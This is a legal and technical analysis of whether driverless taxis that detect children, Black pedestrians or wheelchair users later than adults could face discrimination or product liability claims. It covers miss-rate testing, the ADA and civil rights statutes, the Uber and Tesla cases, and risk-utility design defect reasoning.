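Cascade R-CNN is safer than MGAN for both groups because it misses far fewer children and adults, even though MGAN looks fairer on both ratios. Equal miss rates don't make a detector safe, since one that missed everybody would have them too. For a safety system, a tester should report each group's miss rate first, then the ratio of the miss rates, and then the number of extra misses. In the example with rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, there are 40 extra misses for every 10,000 encounters with children.

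Comparing low miss rates also requires a large test. If a detector misses 0.1% of adults and 0.5% of children, a tester needs about 3,000 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Li and colleagues' test included 591 children, of whom such a detector would miss about three. Each of the 3,000 must be a separate encounter, since a thousand images of one child crossing one road are evidence about only one child. Samples of this size are needed to tell a court how large the gap is, though whether the gap is unlawful is a separate question.

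### A test for a vehicle already on the road

To find out whether a particular taxi detects some pedestrians less well, a tester would run the complete vehicle on a closed track, with the software and settings it uses in traffic. It would drive toward dummies of an adult, a nine-year-old and a wheelchair user, each crossing from the same spot at the same speed. The tester would repeat this by day, at dusk and in the dark, sometimes with the dummy emerging from behind a parked car, and would vary skin tone and clothing separately. The dummies would have to reflect laser light and radio waves as bodies do, or the test would be fair only to vehicles that rely on cameras. Manufacturers may tune their vehicles to fixed scenarios. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* (Perez, Aparicio and colleagues) describes how Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, now adds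 controlled variation to its track tests so that they better reflect real roads.

The tester would record when the vehicle first slows down for each dummy, which takes far fewer runs than counting rare failures. If the response time varies by about 0.3 seconds from run to run, 140 runs with each dummy would give an 80% chance of detecting an average delay of 0.1 seconds, in which a vehicle at 40 kilometres an hour travels 1.1 metres. Fewer than ten runs with each would usually be enough to detect a half-second delay like the one in the girl's case.

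Track tests cover only the situations the tester thought of, so the operator's recordings are also necessary. Human labellers would take a random sample of street encounters, record each pedestrian's apparent group, distance and lighting, and note how far away the vehicle was when it first tracked that person. They would have to work from the raw camera and lidar data, because pedestrians the software never detected do not appear in its logs. Waymo's taxis drive about four million miles a week, so finding 3,000 encounters with children should not take long. But the operator holds the recordings, and the girl's family would need its consent or a court order to use them.

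## Matching riders and pedestrians to a discrimination claim

A detection gap matters in court only if some law forbids it. Riders in a driverless taxi are customers, and several discrimination statutes protect customers against unequal service. The nine-year-old girl whom the taxi hit was a bystander, and her lawyers would have to stretch nearly every one of those statutes to include her.

### Riders with disabilities and the suit against Uber

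Riders with disabilities have the clearest protection. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers private businesses in their dealings with the public, forbids a firm "primarily engaged in the business of transporting people" from discriminating on the basis of disability in "the full and equal enjoyment of specified public ...". A rider need not prove intent. A company violates the provision if it applies unnecessary criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities, or if it fails to make a reasonable modification to its policies.

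The Department of Transportation's rule for taxis, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), gives three examples of discrimination: refusing riders with disabilities who can use the vehicle, refusing to help stow their mobility devices, and charging them more than other riders. These examples were still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Private entities providing taxi service*.

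In September 2025 the Justice Department sued Uber under these provisions, seeking $125 million for riders who had complained. It alleged that drivers routinely refuse people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, and that Uber then charges some of those riders cancellation fees. Uber sometimes returns the fees as credits, but the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) describes an allegation that it limits credits for riders who request them too often. A blind rider whom drivers keep refusing will make many such requests.

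On 5 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Sallie Kim refused to dismiss the government's discrimination case against Uber (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Uber had argued that it is a technology company whose apps connect drivers with riders. Kim rejected that argument because the government had alleged that Uber controls where the service runs, which drivers and vehicles qualify, and what each trip costs. Uber also argued that the experiences of seventeen riders were isolated incidents, given how many drivers it has. The government must eventually show that discrimination was Uber's regular practice to prove a pattern, but Kim noted that there is no minimum number of incidents and that another court had accepted five. She also found that the government had alleged enough control over the drivers for Uber to be liable for what they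 do.

A settlement conference in *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2025) on 11 August lasted almost eight hours and failed. The jury trial will start on 15 February 2028, according to the docket accompanying Pollard's summary of the case. On 9 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) sued Lyft on similar grounds for $53 million. Lyft rejects the accusations, according to ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft alleging discrimination against riders with disabilities* (2026).

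A robotaxi operator would find Uber's arguments harder to make, because it chooses the vehicles, sets the fares and has no independent drivers to blame. Replacing the driver should also end the most common complaint, that drivers refuse riders with service dogs. It is less clear how the duty to help with wheelchairs would apply. The Department's commentary, reproduced in Corada's *Section 37.29 Private Providers of Taxi Service*, bases that duty on taxi drivers routinely helping passengers with luggage. Since a driverless taxi gives no one that help, the operator could claim to treat all riders alike. A rider who cannot lift her chair into the boot could reply that sending an attendant would be a reasonable modification. No court appears to have decided the question.

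A rider who sues on her own under Title III can win a court order and her legal fees, but no compensation. Only the Attorney General can ask for damages on riders' behalf. The U.S. Code also allows a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation, before adjustment for inflation, but counts every discriminatory act proved in one case as a single violation. A company that turned away 10,000 riders could therefore owe the same penalty as one that turned away two. Deterrence depends on whether the Justice Department sues. Its suits against Uber and Lyft show that it still brings disability cases despite the federal retreat from disparate impact.

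### Wheelchairs that do not fold

People whose power wheelchairs cannot fold need a vehicle with a ramp or lift, but the ADA does not require a taxi company to buy accessible cars. Wheelchair users have sued to make Uber and Lyft offer more accessible vehicles by other means, such as policy changes. Judges have let several of these claims proceed, but the Congressional Research Service identified three that went to trial, and the companies won all three. The courts found that none of the proposed changes was likely to produce meaningful service at a reasonable cost. One judge also refused to order a trial-and-error approach, because a plaintiff must propose a concrete modification. That requirement is harder to meet when the technology is new and nobody yet knows what would work.

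One court attributed the lack of service to a shortage of drivers with accessible vehicles who wanted to work for the apps, not to the companies' policies. An operator that buys its own fleet cannot make this argument. Its main protection is the exemption for automobiles, which may not cover every robotaxi. A taxi company that buys a vehicle "other than an automobile", such as a van, must make it accessible or show that wheelchair users get equivalent service. Waymo's newest robotaxi, the Ojai, looks more like a minivan than a saloon car, and no court seems to have decided whether it counts as an automobile.

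Equivalent service is a demanding standard. ADA National Network's *The ADA and Accessible Ground Transportation* lists what to compare, including response times, fares, hours and the area served. The Equal Rights Center sued Uber in Washington, D.C., and its lawyers, Relman Colfax, say it found that waits for an accessible vehicle were up to eight times as long as for a standard car and that fares were almost twice as high. A van operator with similar waits and fares could not claim to offer equivalent service.

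On 20 August 2026, Nevada approved driverless services by Waymo, Tesla and Uber's subsidiary Aviari. Waymo may run up to 1,000 vehicles in its first year but had to meet accessibility and nondiscrimination requirements before starting, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York who uses a 388-pound power wheelchair, was planning a trip to Las Vegas. One company quoted her hotel $373 each way for the ride between the airport and the Strip, Girnus reports in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (2026). On 26 August, Brickl filed an emergency petition asking the Nevada Transportation Authority to halt the rollout until Waymo showed how it would serve people like her.

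Under the Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies*, a driverless taxi company must let passengers indicate that they need an accessible vehicle. If it has none, it must direct them to an accessible alternative, "if available". This is weaker than the requirement Streetsblog reports, which is to provide accessible vehicles on request. The same chapter forbids the company to charge more because of a physical disability, but that ban does not bind the alternative provider. A company that sent Brickl to a service charging $373 might therefore have complied. Her better argument is that Waymo had no arrangement with any accessible provider when the state approved it.

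The Authority told Girnus that non-parties to the application could challenge its decision only in court. Streetsblog disagrees, pointing to a state law that allows petitions within 15 days, and Brickl filed on the sixth. The Authority does not appear to have ruled on the petition. Waymo opened to the public on 14 September with a few dozen vehicles, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. Waymo says it will comply with Nevada's requirements. In July a Waymo spokesperson told a District of Columbia Council committee that the company had found no fully wheelchair-accessible electric vehicle suitable for its technology. If that is true, a court would probably not find it reasonable to order accessible Waymos today, though it could still examine what Waymo offers instead.

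### Service areas and Title II of the Civil Rights Act

A robotaxi company can also treat people unequally through its choice of where to operate. Chen (2026), in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*, reports that the service first covers the area around the Strip. Companies have ordinary reasons to start where demand is dense, but even neutral boundaries can affect racial groups differently. Suppose a city has 200,000 white and 100,000 Black residents, and a company's service zone includes the homes of 120,000 white residents and 30,000 Black residents. The company serves 60% of white residents and 30% of Black residents, an impact ratio of 0.50.

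A Black resident outside the zone would first look at Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which guarantees equal enjoyment of places of public accommodation regardless of race, colour, religion or national origin. But Title II lists the businesses it covers, such as hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and theatres, and the list does not include taxis. Even if a court treated a robotaxi service as a public accommodation, it might require proof of intent to discriminate.

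The leading case on whether Title II requires proof of discriminatory intent left the question open. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs American college sport, barred anyone with a felony conviction from coaching at youth tournaments it certified. Dominic Hardie, a Black coach with such a conviction, sued over the rule's racial effects. The trial judge, Gonzalo Curiel, concluded that Title II does not allow claims based on discriminatory effects alone, and wrote that decisions to the contrary "generally lack support for that conclusion", according to Courthouse News. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to settle the point. It ruled against Hardie because, even if Title II allowed such claims, he had not shown that an equally effective and less discriminatory rule existed.

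Hardie's side relied on *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argued that the decision requires courts to allow claims about effects when a statute's text refers to the consequences of an action, and Title II's guarantee of "full and equal enjoyment" arguably does so. Pacific Legal Foundation (2015) replied that Title II contains no clear statement authorising such claims. The statutory text better supports the reply. Title II forbids discrimination "on the ground of" race, the same phrase as in Title VI of the same Act, and the Supreme Court has held that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination. Congress also added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991 but did not add it to Title II.

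The question matters more for software than for lunch counters. Casey's *Title 2.0* cites statistical studies that found racial disparities in waiting times, cancellations and service availability at companies including Uber and Lyft. Casey argues that when an algorithm makes the decisions, no driver or clerk exercises discretion, so any discrimination will tend to show up only in aggregate data. Casey wants the statute updated for that reason. Until then, a resident who proves her case under Title II gets a court order and legal fees but no damages.

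Some state and local laws are stronger. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act applies to public conveyances and forbids discrimination by "place of residence", so a resident could challenge a boundary without mentioning race. Its effects clause also prohibits practices that have the effect of violating the Act. In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact rules under the state's Law Against Discrimination that cover public accommodations, including public conveyances. In either place, a robotaxi company should record why it drew its boundary where it did and whether it considered a less unequal one.

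### The girl in the road under federal law

The girl's lawyers have to find a law that covers someone who never ordered a ride. To see which laws might apply, suppose that she is Black and uses a wheelchair. Suppose also that the operator's own tests show that its system detects children, Black pedestrians and wheelchair users more slowly, and that nobody intended these differences.

Title II of the Civil Rights Act does not cover the pedestrian's claim because she was crossing a public road, not using a hotel or a restaurant, and was not seeking any service from the taxi company.

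Section 1981, which has no cap on damages, gives everyone the same right as white citizens to make and enforce contracts. A Black rider whom a company refused because of race could use it, but the girl neither had nor sought a contract. Her lawyers could turn to another clause in the same section, which guarantees the equal benefit of laws for "the security of persons and property" and does not mention contracts. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that clause applies to private companies. Even where it does, section 1981 requires intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court held in *General Building Contractors Association v. Pennsylvania* (1982). The girl would have to prove that someone accepted slower detection of Black pedestrians because they were Black. Proof that an engineer knew of the gap and failed to fix it would not be enough.

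Title III of the ADA looks more promising because it does not require intent and protects any "individual". But it protects that individual's enjoyment of a transport service, and a pedestrian in front of a taxi is not using the service. The Ninth Circuit has allowed people to sue who visited businesses mainly to find violations, so a plaintiff need not be a sincere customer, but those plaintiffs had entered the businesses. If a court accepted the girl's claim, it could order the operator to fix its detector, provided she was likely to meet the taxis again, but she would get no damages for her injuries.

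An injured pedestrian is in a stronger position if a public body runs the vehicle. Suppose a city's transit agency bought a driverless shuttle with a federal grant, and the shuttle hit her. Three statutes forbid discrimination in any programme that receives federal money: Title VI for race, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 for disability, and the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 for age. All three protect a person from being "subjected to discrimination under" a funded programme. That wording is not limited to customers, although a court might still decide that a passer-by is not "under" a bus programme.

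A private robotaxi company would rarely fall under these three laws. In *U.S. Department of Transportation v. Paralyzed Veterans of America* (1986), the Supreme Court held that airlines did not become recipients of federal money by using federally funded airports. By the same reasoning, driving on federally funded roads does not make Waymo a recipient.

For race, *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) rules out private suits over discriminatory effects under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Alabama's Department of Public Safety, which received federal money, gave its driving test only in English. Martha Sandoval sued over the effect on people born abroad, relying on Justice Department regulations that forbade practices with discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that private people cannot sue to enforce those regulations and can sue under the statute itself only over intentional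 discrimination. People could still complain to the agencies that provide the money, but the Justice Department has since repealed its own effects rules.

Disability law in the western states has not followed *Sandoval*. In *Payan v. Los Angeles Cmty. College Dist.* (2021), blind students sued a college district under Section 504 and the part of the ADA that governs public bodies. Judge Tallman rejected the district's argument that private people cannot sue over disparate impact under those laws. A federal appeals court in Cincinnati had decided in 2019 that Section 504 does not cover disparate impact, so the result depends on where the crash happens.

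The western courts also help the girl with the bystander problem. In *Barden v. Sacramento* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that maintaining pavements is a public service under the ADA. A wheelchair user at a city crossing is therefore using a city service herself. Her lawyers could argue that a city makes that service less safe for her than for others if it sends a shuttle through the crossing knowing that the shuttle detects wheelchair users late. This is the best discrimination claim any pedestrian has in this example, but it is untested.

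To win damages, she would generally need to show deliberate indifference, meaning that the agency knew a violation was likely and failed to act. A report in the agency's possession showing slow detection of wheelchair users could be proof of this, but an agency that never tested would have no such report. Damages under Section 504 could include medical costs but not emotional distress, which the Supreme Court ruled out in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022).

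The Age Discrimination Act is the only federal law here that protects a nine-year-old because of her age. It covers people of any age, whereas the employment statute starts at 40. It permits a programme to rely on "reasonable factors other than age", and the agency would argue that its detector responds to body size. But the government-wide regulations allow a factor with unequal effects by age only if it has a direct and substantial relationship to the programme's normal operation or to an objective set by statute. Doing worse at detecting small people does not help a shuttle operate, so the agency should lose this argument if a court applies the regulations. The court might instead extend *Sandoval* and hold that private people cannot sue to enforce them. The girl would also have to complain to the funding agency before suing, and could win only a court order and legal fees.

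### State civil rights laws

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles everyone to full and equal services in business establishments. A successful plaintiff recovers at least $4,000 per violation and up to three times her actual losses. Any violation of the ADA also violates the Unruh Act, so if a taxi in California refuses a rider because of her service dog, she can recover damages that are not available under Title III alone.

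The Unruh Act may protect children, although its text does not list age. In *Marina Point v. Wolfson* (1982), the California Supreme Court held that a landlord could not exclude all families with children. Two other decisions matter more for the girl. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), the same court ruled that Unruh claims not based on an ADA violation require intentional discrimination. In *White v. Square* (2019), it allowed a man to sue an online business without signing up because he had intended to use its services, an intention the girl did not have.

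California's Disabled Persons Act fits a pedestrian's claim better because it protects people as pedestrians. It gives people with disabilities the same right as everyone else to the "full and free use" of streets and sidewalks, and anyone who interferes with that right owes at least $1,000. A wheelchair user could argue that a fleet whose cars detect her late interferes with her use of the street. However, cases under this law mostly concern physical barriers and refusals of entry, so a judge may well think that a collision belongs in an injury suit.

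The District of Columbia's effects clause and New Jersey's disparate-impact rules remove the need to prove intent, but neither creates a duty to bystanders. The District's clause applies only to a practice that has the effect of violating another part of the Act, and the part on public accommodations concerns the enjoyment of their services. New Jersey's law concerns what a public accommodation provides to people or withholds from them. Neither would protect a nine-year-old from age discrimination, even as a passenger, because the District defines age as 18 or over and New Jersey's section on public accommodations omits age. Nevada's statute requires driverless taxi companies to adopt a policy against age discrimination, but only toward "a passenger or potential passenger".

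The table assumes that the girl, or someone in her position, sues over a late detection that nobody intended.

| Law | Covers a bystander? | Intent needed? | Who may sue | What they can recover | Covers a child's age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title II of the Civil Rights Act | No | Unsettled | The person harmed; the Attorney General | Court order, legal fees | No |
| Section 1981 | Not under the contract clause; courts disagree about the security clause | Yes | The person harmed | Uncapped compensatory and punitive damages | No |
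| ADA, Title III | Probably not | No | The person harmed; the Attorney General | Order and fees; damages only if the Attorney General sues | No |
| Title VI | Possibly, if the operator receives federal money | Yes | The person harmed; the funding agency can act itself | Order, some damages, fees; the agency can withdraw funds | No |
| Section 504, and the ADA's rules for public bodies | Plausibly, if a public body runs the vehicle | Not for an order; usually deliberate indifference for damages | The person harmed; the federal government | Order, damages for financial loss, fees | No |
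| Age Discrimination Act | Possibly, if the operator receives federal money | Unsettled in private suits | The person harmed, after complaining to the agency; the agency | Order, fees | Yes |
| Unruh Act (California) | Probably not | Yes, unless the ADA is also violated | The person harmed; state and local prosecutors | Up to three times actual losses, with a $4,000 minimum; fees | Possibly |
| Human Rights Act (District of Columbia) | Probably not | No | The person harmed; the District | Compensatory and punitive damages, fees | No, 18 and over |
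| Law Against Discrimination (New Jersey) | Probably not | No | The person harmed; the state | Compensatory and punitive damages, fees | No |

### Whether disparate impact should cover a detection failure

No court appears to have decided whether a pedestrian can bring a disparate-impact claim over what a vehicle failed to detect. Scholars have addressed closely related questions but have not argued for exactly that claim.

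Casey's reasoning about services can extend to safety, since no individual driver decides when a robotaxi brakes either. *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, 2018) explains why scale matters. Human drivers make separate mistakes, but vehicles that share code repeat the same one, so the risk consistently falls on the same kinds of people. If a company's 3,000 taxis all notice children late, that is much closer to a policy than one driver's error would be, and *Inclusive Communities* requires a plaintiff to identify a policy.

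A disparate-impact claim could also help prevent injuries. A court could ask whether the company had a less discriminatory alternative, such as training on more images of children, and order the company to use it. This is the most persuasive reason for extending the doctrine, because compensation for a crash comes one victim at a time, after the injury, and a small increase in risk across a whole group may never be provable in any single case.

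However, all of these laws concern access to something, such as a job, a home or a ride. Being hit by a car is a worse harm than being refused a ride, but it is not a denial of access. A judge who allowed the claim would have to drop the requirement of a customer relationship as well as the requirement of intent. Pacific Legal Foundation objected to liability based on effects alone because Congress had not clearly provided for it, and the same objection would apply to dropping the customer relationship. Liu's article raises the further difficulty that lacking access to an autonomous vehicle is hardly an innate characteristic of the kind that discrimination law protects. Pedestrians as a class therefore have no claim to equal treatment with passengers.

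The doctrine could also produce poor results. A company that proved business necessity would escape liability for a gap that had injured a child. Another could pass a comparison of groups by detecting adults less well, which would make nobody safer. This danger is real, because in earlier tests the detector with more equal miss rates also missed more children. Injury law avoids both problems because liability depends on whether the vehicle was safe enough for the person it hit.

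For judges applying the present statutes, the objections are stronger. A legislature is freer to act, and the argument about prevention gives it a reason to, perhaps by requiring operators to measure and reduce gaps between groups. It would need to choose the protected traits carefully, because current law tends to give the most protection where the evidence of a gap is weakest. Most of these statutes cover race, but the best-known skin-tone gap disappeared when the researchers revised their paper. Disability law gives a pedestrian her most plausible claims, but nobody has published a figure for how often a vehicle misses wheelchair users. The largest measured gap is between children and adults. Research detectors miss children nearly twice as often on average, but few of these laws protect people from discrimination for being young.

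Legislators wrote age protections mostly with older workers in mind, and many distinctions that disadvantage children, such as a minimum age for riding alone, are sensible, but neither fact justifies giving a nine-year-old less protection from a vehicle than her mother. Liu cites the philosopher Patrick Lin for a more disturbing possibility, a car that protects its occupants in an unavoidable crash by steering toward the lightest object. Such a car would systematically put children at greater risk. This deliberate design rule would use weight as a proxy for age, but if a private robotaxi company adopted it, no federal discrimination law discussed here would give an injured child a claim based on her age, and her family would have to sue over the injury itself.

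## Using product liability and vehicle safety law for the same failure

The girl's family could sue over the injury in tort, the branch of civil law that compensates people for wrongful harm, without relying on a discrimination statute. They would have to show that a defective product or someone's carelessness injured her. Her right to sue would not depend on her age, race or disability, or on whether she had ever ordered a ride.

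Courts decided decades ago that bystanders injured by a defective car can sue its manufacturer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a nearly new car swerved across the road and hit an oncoming one, apparently because its drive shaft had come loose. The California Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers because buyers can inspect a car before they buy it.

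A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, expect design to matter most for self-driving vehicles. The taxi that hit the girl was built as its engineers intended, and a warning to passengers would not have helped her.

A robotaxi company may argue that product liability does not apply to it. The doctrine covers firms that sell or otherwise distribute products, and a company that builds its own taxis and keeps them sells only rides. Courts have extended the doctrine to firms that lease goods, but many treat a ride as a service. The family would therefore sue the carmaker and any outside supplier over the product, and the operator for negligence. A software supplier might answer that code is not a product. Rustad (2023), in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*, proposes making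 such suppliers strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) because they now use licence terms to disclaim warranties and cap damages.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test would help the girl because most people would expect a driverless taxi to brake for a child as promptly as for an adult, and her lawyers would not have to explain how the detector works. But courts often refuse to use the test for complex technology. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved it for cases in which jurors can judge the product from everyday experience, and few jurors know how early a camera can detect a child at dusk. Marchant and Bazzi think the test would help injured people most when a vehicle has broken a traffic rule, but the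 girl's taxi may not have broken one.

Most states use some form of the *risk-utility test*, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. Many of them require the injured person to identify a *reasonable alternative design*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published a version in 1998 that treats a design as defective if such an alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe".

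States differ on what a plaintiff must prove. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps plaintiffs when the manufacturer has all the data. Florida's highest court adopted the consumer-expectations test in 2015 and does not require plaintiffs to show an alternative design. In most other states, the girl's lawyers would need an expert who can identify a better system and estimate its cost.

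### The girl's case under risk-utility

Suppose the taxi relies on cameras alone and belongs to a fleet of 3,000 that will drive 900 million miles over five years. The family's expert estimates that late detection at dusk and after dark will seriously injure nine children and six adults in that time, and values each injury at $3 million. These figures are invented.

| Alternative design | Cost over five years | Serious injuries prevented | Value of those injuries | New harm | Net benefit |
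|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more images of children at dusk | $3 million | 4 children | $12 million | None | $9 million |
| Thermal camera on each taxi | $10 million | 6 children, 3 adults | $27 million | None | $17 million |
| Lidar on each taxi | $40 million | 7 children, 4 adults | $33 million | None | −$7 million |
| Lower confidence threshold after sunset | $1 million | 5 children, 2 adults | $21 million | $24 million, from cars hitting taxis that brake for nothing | −$4 million |

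A thermal camera, which detects body heat, has the largest net benefit. Retraining prevents fewer injuries but may be harder for the company to argue against, because it needs no new hardware. The options prevent some of the same injuries, so if the taxis already had thermal cameras, retraining might prevent only one more, a $3 million benefit that would just cover its cost.

Lidar prevents the most injuries, but its cost exceeds its estimated benefits. If the expert valued a serious injury at $4 million, the benefits would be $44 million and would exceed the cost. A jury does not have to follow this calculation, and the two sides will dispute each input.

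The lower threshold is not a reasonable alternative because the extra braking injures more people than it protects. An alternative that would have saved the plaintiff is still unreasonable if it creates other dangers at least as large.

The expert must also show that the alternative would have helped this girl. Suppose the taxi was travelling at 40 kilometres an hour and began to brake hard five metres before it reached her, so that it hit her at about 26 kilometres an hour. If it had reacted half a second earlier, as it would have for an adult, it would have stopped nearly two metres short. If a thermal camera had let it react only a fifth of a second earlier, it would still have hit her, at about 17 kilometres an hour and with roughly two-fifths of the energy it had at 26. The court would then have to separate the injuries she would have suffered anyway from those the design added.

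### What group evidence adds

The girl's lawyers obtain the company's test results, which show that at dusk the system reacts late to 20% of children and 10% of adults. The results show that the company had notice of the risk. If the same file includes a retrained version that reacted late to only 12% of children, it also shows that a better design was feasible.

The figures do not prove that the taxi reacted late because she was a child. At the adult rate, the system would still have reacted late to 10 of every 100 children, so only 10 of the 20 late reactions are linked to being a child. Civil plaintiffs must usually show that a cause is more likely than not, and 50% falls just short. Some courts facing this problem in drug and chemical cases look for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk. In the eight-detector study, the average miss rate for children was 1.85 times that for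 adults, which puts the share of misses linked to being a child at about 46%. For one of the better detectors, the ratio was five, which puts the share at 80%.

But a product claim does not require her to prove that her age made the difference. A design that detects everybody earlier would have protected her too, whatever the reason for the delay. The vehicle's recordings are also much better evidence of what happened to her than any average. An expert can run the same sensor data through the retrained model and see when it reacts, or replace her with an adult in a simulation.

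If the company fixed the detector after the crash, federal evidence rules generally bar the family from using the fix to prove that the old design was defective. The family may still use it to prove that a better design was feasible if the company disputes that. The bar does not cover an improved version that the company had finished but not yet installed before the crash. California's state courts do not apply the bar to strict product liability claims.

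### Negligence, and a firm that knew

A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct. The family would ask whether a reasonably careful company would have tested its system on children, slowed its taxis at dusk or kept them off certain streets. A company that avoided learning about the gap does not escape liability, because a careful company would have tested for it. Conduct can matter more than detection, as in the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona. According to Marchant and Bazzi, the lidar reportedly detected Elaine Herzberg six seconds before the car hit her, long enough to stop, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking. Her family sued, and Uber quickly settled.

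A company that knew of a gap and put the taxis on the road anyway may also face punitive damages. Most states require strong proof, often "clear and convincing" evidence, that the company consciously disregarded a serious danger. An engineer's warning that the system reacted late to children, followed by a decision to launch before retraining it, might be enough, but an honest disagreement about the test's reliability probably would not be.

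The risk-utility test gives a company reason to compare the cost of a fix with the injuries it would prevent, but jurors may be appalled that it did so. Marchant and Bazzi list manufacturers' cost-benefit analyses among the things that turn jurors against them, along with secrecy and exaggerated claims of safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), jurors heard that Ford knew about weaknesses in the Pinto's fuel system and had cheap ways to fix them, and they awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A company that studied thermal cameras, found them worth $17 million more than they cost and rejected them would be in similar trouble. One that rejected lidar based on the figures above would have a reasonable explanation, but it would still have to tell jurors that it had valued a child's injury at $3 million.

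### The scale of damages in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best recent guide to the sums involved is a case in which a car hit two bystanders. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

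In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

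Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury blamed the driver most. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. If the court multiplies Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million, which would cut the $200 million punitive award by about $72 million. If it instead multiplies the total losses implied by the jury's figures, about $129 million, the limit would not reduce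 the award.

The most important objection for pedestrian detection comes from business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief urging the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court agreed in broad terms, a carmaker could answer a claim about thermal cameras by showing that few cars have them. That would be a poor rule, because carmakers would never have to improve a design as long as none of them did. The narrower concern is fair, since a jury should not treat the existence of a better sensor as proof that every car without it is defective. The risk-utility test addresses this concern by taking the sensor's cost into account.

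The verdict's size may not carry over to a robotaxi. Tesla could put two-thirds of the blame on McGee, but a robotaxi has no driver to blame. The company may try to blame the girl instead. If a jury set her losses at $8 million and found her 10% at fault, she would receive $7.2 million in most states. Courts generally judge a child's conduct against that of a reasonable child of the same age. In North Carolina, where an adult's own negligence can defeat the whole claim, the law presumes that a child between seven and fourteen was incapable of negligence unless the defendant proves otherwise.

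### Whether "safer than human drivers" is an answer

The company will tell the jury that its taxis injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would, but this is a weak defence to a claim over a particular design, even if it is true. Marchant and Bazzi compare it with General Motors' defence of pickup trucks with fuel tanks mounted on their sides. GM argued that these trucks were safer overall than trucks with rear tanks, even if they were slightly more dangerous in side impacts. Judges and juries considered only the kind of crash in front of them. One jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, although an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Likewise, showing that a vaccine protects most people does not free its maker from liability to a patient it harmed.

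The defence is mistaken because the risk-utility test compares the taxi's design with the same taxi fitted with a thermal camera or trained on better data, not with a human driver. Overall safety matters when the proposed change would itself hurt people, which is why the lower threshold failed. If retraining the detector on children made it miss more adults, the company could cite that, but a good general safety record does not show that such a trade-off exists.

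The company has a serious policy argument that if liability makes robotaxis too expensive to run, human drivers will replace them and more children will be hurt. Marchant and Bazzi give the example of vaccines, which lawsuits were driving off the market until Congress set up a separate compensation scheme in 1986. They expect makers of self-driving vehicles to face more claims even as crashes fall, because lawyers can argue in almost any crash that the vehicle should have anticipated it. Judges may also be harsher on the technology. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 967 trial judges descriptions of identical accidents caused by either a self-driving or a human-driven vehicle. The judges assigned more responsibility to the self-driving vehicle and awarded more for the same injuries.

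But a safer fleet also has fewer injuries to pay for. Suppose again that the taxis injure eight pedestrians where human drivers would have injured 100. At $3 million per injury, full liability would cost $24 million for the eight and $300 million for the 100. Awards per injury would have to be more than twelve times as large to cancel the advantage. Punitive damages are the main liability risk for a safe fleet, and a company can reduce that risk by fixing the gaps it finds.

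The average may hide a loss for a group that the taxis serve badly. If human drivers would have injured 20 children and 80 adults, and the taxis injure 25 children and five adults, total injuries fall by 70% but injuries to children rise. The company could not answer an injured child's parents by citing the overall reduction. If children benefit, but less than adults, tort law still lets the parents argue that the company could have done better at modest cost.

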